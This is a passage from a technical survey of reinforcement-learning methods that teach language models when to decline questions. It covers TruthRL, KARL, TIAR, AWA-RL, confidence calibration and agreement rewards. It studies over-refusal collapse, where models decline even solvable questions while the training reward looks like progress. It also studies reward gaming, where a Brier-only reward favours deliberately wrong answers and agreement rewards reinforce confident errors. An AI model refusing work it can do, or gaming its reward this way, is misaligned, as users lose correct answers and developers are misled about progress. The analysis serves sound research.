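Instructions alone may not be enough to make models decline questions when they should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models of the time that a wrong answer would lose them points, with penalties ranging from 1 to 100. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong on 10% of questions loses an average of about nine points per question, while declining every question would score zero. Zhao and colleagues did find that prompts had large effects, but they tested obscure facts,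 whereas Mohamadi, Wang and Li used school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science.

### Scoring a refusal between right and wrong

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward in GRPO so that a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. It compares this with a two-valued rule that gives −1 to both refusals and wrong answers.

Suppose a group of eight chains contains one refusal and seven wrong answers. Under the three-valued rule, the mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The refusal's advantage is 0.875/0.33 ≈ 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125/0.33 ≈ −0.38, so the update makes the refusal much more likely. Under the two-valued rule, all eight chains score −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

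More generally, let a wrong answer cost λ points. A refusal scores 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean is negative, which happens when

right chains / (right chains + wrong chains) < λ/(1 + λ).

GRPO reinforces refusals on a question when the success rate among the chains that attempt an answer is below the threshold from Chow's rule. With λ = 1, this happens when wrong chains outnumber right ones. If four chains are right, three are wrong and one declines, the refusal gets an advantage of about −0.13, so the model learns to attempt the question.

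These rewards work only if at least one chain declines. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on the MATH problems with a similar reward. The model declined 0.03% of the problems before training and none afterwards. Fine-tuning it first on examples of refusals made it decline, but also made it less accurate.

### Results with and without search results

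Wei and colleagues trained two ordinary instruction-following models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. They prompted the models to reason step by step but capped each response at 2,048 tokens during training, so the results come from short reasoning. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG, with and without retrieved web pages in the prompt.

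| Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No web pages, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 0.85 | 53% |
| No web pages, two-valued reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 1.00 | 57% |
| No web pages, three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 0.55 | 30% |
| Web pages, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 0.92 | 47% |
| Web pages, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 1.00 | 40% |
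| Web pages, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 0.76 | 26% |

The two-valued reward produces the most right answers and almost eliminates refusals. With web pages, it produces 3.7 points more right answers than the three-valued reward, but also 20.1 points more wrong ones. Only about one in six of the additional answers is right, so the model trained with the three-valued reward seems to decline mostly when it would have answered wrongly. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, that model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

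The three-valued reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% without retrieval and from 54.1% to 18.8% with it, averaged over the four test sets. Right answers fell by about one percentage point without retrieval and rose by almost seven with it. The effect also carried over somewhat to school mathematics. On GSM8K, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, although the model declined only 2.7% of the problems.

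The transfer was weaker on MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining several facts. Without retrieval, Llama answered 8.2% of these questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly. If the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, Llama would have scored higher by declining every question.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for declining, besides the neutral reward of 0. When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, declining for a reward of r scores higher on average than answering if the chance of being right is below (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the models trained with them declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the CRAG questions, respectively. The neutral reward gave the best result on the team's main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, but that measure also scores a refusal as zero. If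 a refusal scored half a point instead, the model trained with 0.5 would beat the neutral one by 51.6 to 49.2.

Before training, taking a majority vote over more samples gave Llama fewer wrong answers and more refusals on CRAG. After training with the two-valued reward, the vote almost never produced a refusal, even with many samples. Training only for accuracy may therefore weaken a vote-based decline rule as well as the model's own tendency to decline.

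Giving a model a point for declining only when the answer key says "No Answer" teaches it to recognise unanswerable questions, not the limits of its own ability. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, used this reward to train small models on questions, some of them unanswerable, about dates, after first fine-tuning the models on worked reasoning. For example, the question of who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967 has no answer, because she divorced in 1965. On a question that has an answer, a refusal and a wrong answer both earn zero, so a model that doesn't know the answer still does best to guess.

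### Different penalties produce different models

Reinforced Hesitation, a method by Mohamadi and colleagues, uses an adjustable penalty, λ, for wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B separately with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The questions were logic puzzles about five to seven people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who is who.

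This model reasons at length, unlike the one in the TruthRL experiments. Before training, its chains averaged over 3,000 tokens, with a limit of 4,096. Training shortened them, to between 1,200 and 2,200 tokens at the higher penalties, partly because a chain that hit the limit lost 1.5λ points.

With no penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. With λ = 1, it declined 19.5% of the test puzzles and was right on about 95% of those it answered. With λ = 10, it was right on over 99% of its answers but declined almost all the harder puzzles, and with λ = 20 it declined every puzzle.

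The team then scored every model under every penalty. The model trained without a penalty earned 0.837 points per puzzle when errors were free and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points, which implies that about 16% of its answers were wrong. The score of the model trained with λ = 5 fell only from 0.659 to 0.547, which implies that it got about 66% right and 0.6% wrong. The second model is therefore the better choice when errors would have serious consequences, even though it solves fewer puzzles. The evidence covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle with unambiguous answers.

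### Passing a declined question on

A system can also use refusals to decide where to spend more computation. Mohamadi and colleagues call one such method cascading. The most cautious model gets the question first. If it declines, the question passes to the model with the next-lower penalty, and so on down to the model trained without one. In self-cascading, the system asks the same model again until it answers or the budget runs out. Both methods stop at the first answer, whereas a majority vote requires every chain to finish.

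| Strategy | Chains per question | Right | Wrong or malformed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, one chain | 1 | 85% | about 15% | almost none |
| λ = 0, majority vote | 64 | 88% | about 12% | almost none |
| λ = 1, one chain | 1 | 77.5% | about 3% | 19.5% |
| λ = 1, majority vote | 64 | 79.5% | about 1.5% | 19% |
| λ = 1, asked again after a refusal | at most 64 | 92.5% | about 7% | 0.5% |
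| Five models in turn | 2.2 on average | 88.1% | about 11.5% | under 1% |

Passing questions down the line of five models matches the accuracy of a 64-chain vote with an average of 2.2 chains per question, but it requires training each one separately. Only one model is needed if it is asked again whenever it declines to answer. With up to four attempts per question, the λ = 1 model surpasses the 85% accuracy of the model that always answers. Since 80.5% of questions need only the first chain, this uses at most 1 + 3 × 0.195 ≈ 1.6 chains per question on average.

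The vote on the λ = 1 model is a weak baseline because it counts "I don't know" as an answer. Leaving refusals out of the count would test more fairly whether asking again beats voting.

Both strategies also undo much of the caution from training. Going from one attempt to 64 adds about 15 points of right answers and four of wrong ones, so roughly 79% of the additional answers are right. That is worthwhile when the penalty for an error is one point, but not when it is five, which raises the threshold to 83%. The results are much worse on some questions. If a model declines 85% of the time, answers wrongly 10% of the time and correctly 5%, it will almost certainly answer within 64 attempts, and that answer will be wrong two times out of three. A system that must keep selective risk low should limit the number of attempts or pass the question to a person.

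### Rewards that change with difficulty

The same reward can produce models that decline at very different rates. Jha and colleagues used the same three reward values as TruthRL on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. After training, Granite-3.3-2B declined 78% of the questions and Qwen3-4B declined 16%. Granite is less accurate, so it should decline more, but it also lost most of its correct answers, which fell from 45% to 15%. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the test set had only about 100 questions.

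Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the incentive for each question using the group that GRPO has already sampled. Let p be the share of right answers among the chains that attempt one. Declining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p, so its net value is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

The formula 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, gives 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Pan and colleagues present it as a correction to TruthRL's fixed threshold of 0.5. But if 1 − 2p is the reward for declining and 2p − 1 is the expected reward for attempting, the two are still equal at p = 0.5, so the formula strengthens the incentive to decline below that threshold and to attempt above it without changing the threshold itself.

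Using this value as the reward for declining can make the model learn less from a rare success on a hard question, because GRPO compares every chain with the group's mean. Suppose one chain is right, three decline and four are wrong, so p = 0.2 and 1 − 2p = 0.6. Raising the reward for the three refusals from 0 to 0.6 also raises the mean, and the right chain's advantage drops from 1.98 to 1.34. In the team's test, this version lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points compared with TruthRL's reward.

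TIAR instead computes the advantages from the usual rewards of 1, 0 and −1, then adds 1 − 2p to each refusal's advantage.

| Advantage in the example | Right chain | Each refusal | Each wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 1.98 | 0.54 | −0.90 |
| 1 − 2p as the reward | 1.34 | 0.87 | −0.99 |
| TIAR | 1.98 | 1.14 | −0.90 |

Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions from CRAG, with eight chains per group. Chains were again limited to 2,048 tokens, which is too short for extended reasoning. On *AbstentionBench*, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets. Abstention F1 combines the share of refusals that were warranted with the share of questions warranting refusal that the model declined to answer. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 72.6% against 72.7%. Winning 17 of 31 comparisons is close to chance, and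 each result comes from a single training run, so the benefit over a fixed reward remains unproven.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, apply a similar idea to search agents, which look up information several times before they answer. Their method, AWA-RL, estimates the success rate p on each training question beforehand, using a version of the model that always answers. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal

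1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For p = 0.3, declining earns 0.7 when γ = 1 but only 0.21 when γ = 0.2, so the second setting makes an attempt worthwhile. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 moves the break-even success rate from 0.5 to about 0.25. The purpose is to offset the temptation to decline early, since refusing takes much less work than a series of searches.

AWA-RL then corrects the reward for declining during training. The reward falls when the agent declines more often in a batch than the estimates predict, and rises when it declines less often. Suppose the estimates predict refusals on 40% of questions and the agent declines 60%. That is a third of the way from 40% to 100%, so the reward moves a third of the way from its base value to −1. A base reward of 0.21 becomes about −0.19.

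The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, which was first trained on 5,000 search sessions generated by gpt-oss-120b. It isn't a reasoning model, and it reasons between searches rather than in one long derivation. The table gives averages over three sets of questions that require combining facts.

| Reward for declining | Right | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 44% |
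| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 35% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 34% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 26% |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL raised the share of right answers by four points over the fixed reward, at about the same selective risk. The advantage was much larger when the agent had no prior training on search sessions. In that setting, even a fixed reward of 0.05 led the agent to refuse 99.9% of questions. Other methods, such as KARL, also try to prevent this collapse. AWA-RL requires a preliminary run over all the training questions, and its estimates of p go out of date as the model improves. TIAR avoids both problems by estimating p anew from each group of eight chains, but so few chains give only a rough estimate.

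### When success rate and agreement disagree

In these formulas, p is the rate at which chains reach the correct answer, not the share that agree on an answer. If six of eight chains answer 2005, the other two decline, and the correct answer is 1993, agreement is 6/8 = 0.75 but the success rate is 0. The table compares TruthRL's reward with one that treats the majority answer as correct.

| Signal | Reward for 2005 | Reward for declining | Advantage of 2005 | Advantage of declining |
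|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −1 | 0 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Majority answer | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The advantages have the same size but opposite signs. The model learns to decline this question when scored against the answer key, but learns to repeat its mistake when scored by agreement. Some methods use agreement because it needs no key. The formula in TIAR reverses in the same way, adding 1 to the advantage of a refusal when p is the success rate and subtracting 1 when p is the share of attempted answers that match the majority.

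Training against an answer key can penalise errors that a vote among sampled chains misses, including those that appear in every attempted answer. The model has no key once deployed, so it has to recognise similar questions from what it learned. Wei and colleagues' results offer indirect evidence that it can. Before TruthRL training, many of Llama's most confident outputs on CRAG were wrong, and the training reduced the share of wrong answers among confident outputs. But the study grouped outputs by confidence, not by agreement among chains. Training would probably not correct a misconception that affects none of the training questions.

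A success rate also describes a single chain, which may be right less often than a vote over several. Suppose three of eight chains are right, four give different wrong answers and one declines. The vote returns the right answer. But only three of the seven attempts succeeded, so TruthRL's reward gives the refusal a positive advantage of 0.13. The right chains get a larger advantage, 1.21, and repeated training may make the model answer correctly more often. If the model learns to decline instead, the system loses an answer that voting would have found.

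## Why a penalty for errors can teach a model to refuse everything

Chow's rule gives the best policy when a system's probability of being right is known. Training has to reach that policy through many small updates, and a penalty for errors can make those updates lead to a different policy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a model drifts towards declining every question, including those it can solve. The paper also reports producing this collapse in two small models that give short answers.

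### How refusal spreads to easy questions

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −4.5 and a refusal 0, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 4.5/5.5 ≈ 0.82. Suppose also that half of the training questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while it gets 20% of the hard half right. Answering an easy question scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones.

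Che and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability a, and training adjusts the log-odds v = ln(a/(1 − a)). If answering a question earns m points on average, training changes v in proportion to

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The β term comes from the KL penalty, which many training set-ups use to keep a model close to its original version. β is the penalty's strength and v₀ is the original log-odds. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore barely changes, even on questions where answering would earn points.

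In the example, a model that starts by answering nearly everything loses about 1.5 points per answer on average. If a single setting controls how willing it is to answer any question, training lowers that setting, and the model answers fewer questions, both easy and hard. It could still learn to tell the two kinds apart, but the same factor slows that learning too. The average reward rises towards zero because the model makes fewer mistakes, so the training curve seems to show progress.

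The KL penalty does little to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. Suppose β = 0.001 and the model originally answered 88% of questions. When it answers only one in 10,000, the penalty's pull back toward answering is less than 1% as strong as the reward's average push toward refusing.

The collapse needs three conditions, and in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one prevents it:

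- Answering every question loses points on average. With a penalty of 1, answering would earn 0.1 points on average in the example, so training would raise the shared willingness to answer.
- The questions share a confidence signal with a limited range. If each question had its own gate, the losses on hard questions couldn't affect the easy ones, and with a small β each gate would settle on the side that Chow's rule recommends. If the signal had no upper limit, the model would keep answering the questions with the strongest signal.
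- Declining is an action that the model chooses during training. If it has to answer every time and report a confidence, there is no probability of answering to shrink the updates.

In theory the collapse is temporary. The few answers that remain gradually shift towards easy questions until the expected reward for answering again exceeds that for refusing, but this can take longer than any realistic training run.

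### How GRPO changes the threshold

GRPO adds a separate problem when answers are rare. Suppose one of eight chains answers and the other seven decline. If the answer is right, the scores have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so its advantage is 2.65. If it is wrong, the mean is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its advantage is −2.65. A penalty of 1 or 20 would give the same advantage as the 4.5 used here, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty.

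If the answer is right with probability q, its average advantage is 2.65 × (2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. This lowers the learned threshold for answering from 0.82 to 0.5. The model should decline a question with a success rate of 0.7, since answering loses 0.65 points on average, but GRPO makes the model more likely to answer.

Once several chains in a group answer, the size of the penalty matters again and training pushes the answer rate back down. If each question has its own gate, the answer rate for questions between the two thresholds settles near one divided by the group size. The number of chains per group then determines how often the model answers these questions, even though that number is unrelated to how serious a mistake is.

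Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold, but doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every chain gets the same score, and sampling new ones, doesn't prevent it either.

### The collapse in trained models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times and Qwen2.5-7B once on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. The first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could directly read the probability that the model would answer. Their training method didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the GRPO effect can't explain the results.

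On 500 held-out questions from the easier group, the 1.5B model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the refusals on the easy ones.

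The 7B model declined more often from the start, answering only about half of the questions it could solve. Its answer probability still collapsed by the tenth update and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates. It then recovered to a median of 1.0, though the mean reached only 0.65. This was a single run, so it can't show how often such a recovery happens.

These models had to decide before writing anything, whereas a reasoning model can work on a problem first and decline at the end. Che and colleagues also didn't test refusals in free text or models from other families.

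In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a setting closer to that of reasoning models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, no KL penalty, and a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.4 for a refusal and 0 for a mistake. A standard method led the model to decline every training problem. Trained with a different objective, the same model got 21% right and declined 58%, so it was able to solve some of the problems. A model that stops attempting problems early in training also loses the chance to learn to solve them.

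### KARL and the fixed reward

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same fixed three-valued reward as TruthRL, using 19,200 factual questions from Natural Questions, again with short answers. Refusals rose quickly at the start while correct answers fell, and with a batch size of 64 the model soon declined every question.

Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only mistakes and refusals. These were the most common groups that included both refusals and answers, and a refusal gets a positive advantage in all of them. The model therefore learns to decline before it learns which questions it can answer.

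Their remedy makes the reward depend on whether any chain in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers score 1, and mistakes and refusals both score −1. If none is, refusals score 1 and mistakes score −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions instead use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so on those questions, groups with only mistakes and refusals don't affect training. The second stage uses the group-based reward on every question.

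| Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama, fixed reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, fixed reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

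KARL recovers many right answers, but whether it is better depends on how much mistakes matter. For Qwen, it adds 14.4 points of right answers and 19.1 points of wrong ones compared with the fixed reward, so it does worse if a wrong answer is given the same weight as a right one. Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score that also penalises low coverage, on which KARL gets 51.3 and the fixed reward 26.0. Some of the caution they set out to remove was justified, since Qwen got only about a third of its attempts right before training.

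The group-based reward also encourages attempts on questions that the model rarely gets right. If the success rate is 10%, a group of eight chains has a 57% chance of containing at least one right answer, and when it does, the reward penalises refusals in that group as heavily as mistakes.

### Why some fixed rewards succeeded

TruthRL and TIAR used three-valued rewards and reduced errors without refusals growing out of control. Che and colleagues point out that both used a penalty of 1, which already puts the intended threshold at 1/2, so the GRPO shift makes no difference. They also suggest that the training questions were easy enough that a model could earn points by answering all of them, especially with web pages in the prompt.

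The second explanation fits only some of the results. Without web pages, TruthRL's Llama model started with slightly more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, so answering lost points on average. But after training, it still answered more than half of the questions. The average loss of points was small, and a full language model can probably distinguish questions better than the limited signal in the theory allows.

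A fixed reward therefore doesn't always cause a collapse, but the risk should grow with the penalty and the share of questions the model gets wrong. This fits the result of Mohamadi and colleagues, whose model declined every puzzle when the penalty for a mistake was 20 points. Developers need to monitor coverage during training, because the average reward rises even during a collapse.

### Training a confidence report instead

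To fix this, Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The confidence is trained with a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest report the best expected score. The system declines to answer only in deployment, when c is below the chosen threshold.

One such rule is the Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected score is

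1 − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)².

Only the last term depends on c, so the best report is c = q. For q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, reporting 0.9 earns 0.75 and reporting 1 earns 0.70. The slope with respect to c is 2(q − c), which is 1.4 when q = 0.7 and c = 0. Training therefore pushes a confidence stuck at zero strongly upwards, but it barely moves a gate stuck at zero.

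When training can change the answers as well as the reported confidence, the Brier score alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the model's chance of being right is q = 0.3, an honest report scores 0.79 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 1. Adding a reward α for being right fixes this if α is above 1. The expected score for an honest report then rises with q for every q, because its slope is α − 1 + 2q.

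Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this failure in practice in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets when it was trained on the Brier score alone. When correctness and the Brier score had equal weight (α = 1), accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training on correctness alone. When the Brier score had twice the weight of correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but hardly changed on another.

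Che and colleagues used α = 2. On questions that the 1.5B model mostly gets right, coverage rose from 0.47 to about 0.8, and the 7B model reached 0.98. But a small component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these runs don't test confidence that the model writes out.

Declining can also remain an action if the objective changes. Arora and colleagues maximise

(1 − c) × ln(probability of a right answer) + c × ln(1 − probability of a wrong answer),

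where c is now the value of a refusal. The slope of a logarithm grows as the probability shrinks, which cancels the factor that stalls ordinary training. On mathematics problems, this method got more right answers at a given error rate than a model trained with correctness plus the Brier score and a threshold on its stated confidence. That comparison used α = 1, and the 1.7B version of the confidence model learned to report only 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so a better-trained confidence might have done better.

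The logarithms also weaken the threshold. If a fraction q of attempts succeed, the objective is highest when the model attempts the question with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q), or always if q is at least c. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the model should attempt the question 40% of the time, while under Chow's rule it would always decline. On AIME problems, this setting of c reduced the 4B model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems and lowered its right answers by only 3.1 points, but roughly a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

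### When stated confidence hardly varies

When a model writes its confidence as text, part of the original problem returns, because the model has to sample a value before training can reward it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses to mathematics problems. They prove that the update for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model samples it. After Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward based on correctness and the Brier score, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

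Their method, CalibSFT, adds a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each training question, checks them against the answer key and gives each response the target

0.5 × success rate on the question + 0.5 × (1 if this response is right, 0 if wrong).

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.8 for each right response and 0.3 for each wrong one. These targets average 0.6, the success rate, so they reflect the question's difficulty while still separating right responses from wrong ones. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence from all selected responses but the reasoning only from the right ones.

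The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length, averaged over eight mathematics and eight general benchmarks. The gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | Gap, mathematics | AUROC, general | Gap, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 34.4 | 65.7 | 46.9 |
| CalibSFT only | 79.9 | 14.2 | 61.2 | 25.5 |
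| Correctness plus Brier score | 82.4 | 14.5 | 69.4 | 31.2 |
| CalibSFT, then the same reward | 86.3 | 8.6 | 71.3 | 18.2 |

CalibSFT improved both measures for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, without lowering average accuracy. Training used only mathematics. On general questions, a gap of 18 points remains, which is too large to use the stated confidence directly in Chow's rule.

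### Training for accuracy and declining afterwards

The simplest alternative is to leave both refusals and confidence out of the training reward. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to answer correctly, then withheld answers with low scores on a separate confidence measure. They compared this method, TAPS, with three methods that train models to refuse. A trained refusal policy has a fixed coverage, meaning the share of questions it answers, so they set the TAPS threshold to match that coverage and compared selective risk, the error rate among answered questions.

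The tests ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on three sets of factual questions. The table gives average selective risk for two confidence scores, one from semantic entropy over sampled answers and one from a probe of the model's internal activations.

| Method that sets the coverage | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
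|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning on refusals) | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO (changing refusal rewards) | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, refusal reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |

TAPS clearly beats the first two methods, but its lead over TruthRL is small. Across three versions of TruthRL with different refusal rewards, the probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average overall. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where the average difference was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly ahead.

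Zhang and colleagues also examined why TruthRL beats a threshold on the original model. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, and 84.6% of those declined using semantic entropy at the same coverage. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to decline, and its advantage came from answering more questions correctly. Training for accuracy alone also provides that improvement.

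A threshold also lets one model serve users with different tolerances for error. TruthRL's refusal reward requires a separate training run for each value, and raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. In TruthRL's own tests on CRAG, the same increase changed the refusal rate by 18 points, so the reward's effect seems to depend on the questions.

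TruthRL's experiments with majority voting suggested that accuracy training can weaken the agreement signal. The AUROC of semantic entropy often fell substantially for Llama, while most changes were modest for the two Qwen models. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training, but it needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations. Semantic entropy needs neither, but it requires several samples per question.

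## Agreement itself as the training signal

Agreement is an attractive training reward because it can be measured without an answer key. Researchers have used it to teach models to say when they are unsure, and to replace the answer key when none is available. In both cases, training can raise agreement without making the answers more accurate.

### Rewarding "sure" when the answers agree

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, train a model to follow each answer with "sure" or "unsure", and count "unsure" as abstention. Their method, FiSCoRe, uses GRPO with ten sampled answers per question. Answers that a small model judges to imply each other go into the same cluster. An answer earns one point for "sure" if its cluster has at least five answers, or for "unsure" if its cluster is smaller, and nothing otherwise.

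Suppose six of the ten answers are 2005, three are 2004 and one is 1993, which is right.

| Answer | Cluster size | Points for "sure" | Points for "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 (wrong) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2004 (wrong) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1993 (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule depends only on the size of each cluster, so here it rewards confidence in the wrong answer, 2005, and doubt about the right one. It would give the same points if 2005 were right.

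An and Xu add a reward for right answers, which requires the answer key, because they say the model could otherwise learn to repeat one wrong answer and call it "sure". In their test without this reward, however, Qwen2.5-7B declined almost every TriviaQA question. Under that setup, scattered answers marked "unsure" earn as much as matching answers marked "sure". The choice of training questions probably pushed the model toward "unsure", since An and Xu had removed those with a semantic entropy below 1, on which the answers mostly agreed. Even a question whose answers split six, three and one would fall below that cutoff, with an entropy of 0.90 nats.

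The accuracy reward also leaves the incentive to say "sure" unchanged. In the published settings, a right answer gets four points and a confidence label that fits the cluster gets one. Suppose every answer in the example has the label that gets the point, except for one of the six 2005 answers, which is labelled "unsure". The right answer scores 5, the unsure 2005 scores 0 and the other eight score 1. The right answer's advantage is then 2.92, while a confident 2005 gets −0.24 and the unsure one gets −1.02. Training therefore discourages the wrong answer more when it is labelled "unsure". The accuracy reward helps by making the right answer, 1993, more common, but it has no effect if none of the ten answers is right.

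### Losses on familiar questions, gains on new ones

An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from Pararel, a set of simple facts, and tested them on Pararel, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ. Two of the methods they compared use supervised fine-tuning. R-Tuning teaches the model to say "I don't know" where its original answer was wrong, and SE-Tuning does so where semantic entropy was high. A third, GRPO-SE, applies GRPO to the same data as SE-Tuning.

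The table gives their reliability score, which combines how well a model keeps answering questions it originally got right with how well it declines those it got wrong. The maximum score is 100. The columns for new sets show averages over the three sets.

| Method | Llama, Pararel | Llama, new sets | Qwen, Pararel | Qwen, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for "sure" or "unsure" | 69.3 | 36.3 | 80.2 | 49.7 |
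| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 44.2 | 82.7 | 47.1 |
| SE-Tuning | 76.6 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 48.9 |
| GRPO-SE | 73.9 | 57.2 | 79.0 | 62.8 |
| FiSCoRe | 74.3 | 64.8 | 76.6 | 70.8 |

On Pararel, FiSCoRe scores 4.7 points below R-Tuning with Llama and 6.1 points below it with Qwen. A plain prompt also scores higher than FiSCoRe with Qwen. On the new datasets, FiSCoRe has the highest score in all six comparisons.

Part of the loss on Pararel may come from the score, which gives no credit for a question that the original model got wrong and the trained one gets right. There were many such questions, since Llama's share of right answers on Pararel rose from 48.8% to 59.4% under FiSCoRe. On Natural Questions, its share fell from 37.1% to 21.7%, a large drop, though it fell further under R-Tuning, to 10.8%.

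The comparison doesn't isolate the value of agreement because An and Xu didn't test a version that rewards "sure" for right answers and "unsure" for wrong ones, though they had the answer key for every training question. They also limited answers to 64 tokens, with no reasoning beforehand, so the results are evidence about single-answer sampling in 7B and 8B models.

### The majority answer as the label

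Other methods train without an answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model samples many chains on an unlabelled question, often from the test set. Chains that end in the majority answer receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0.

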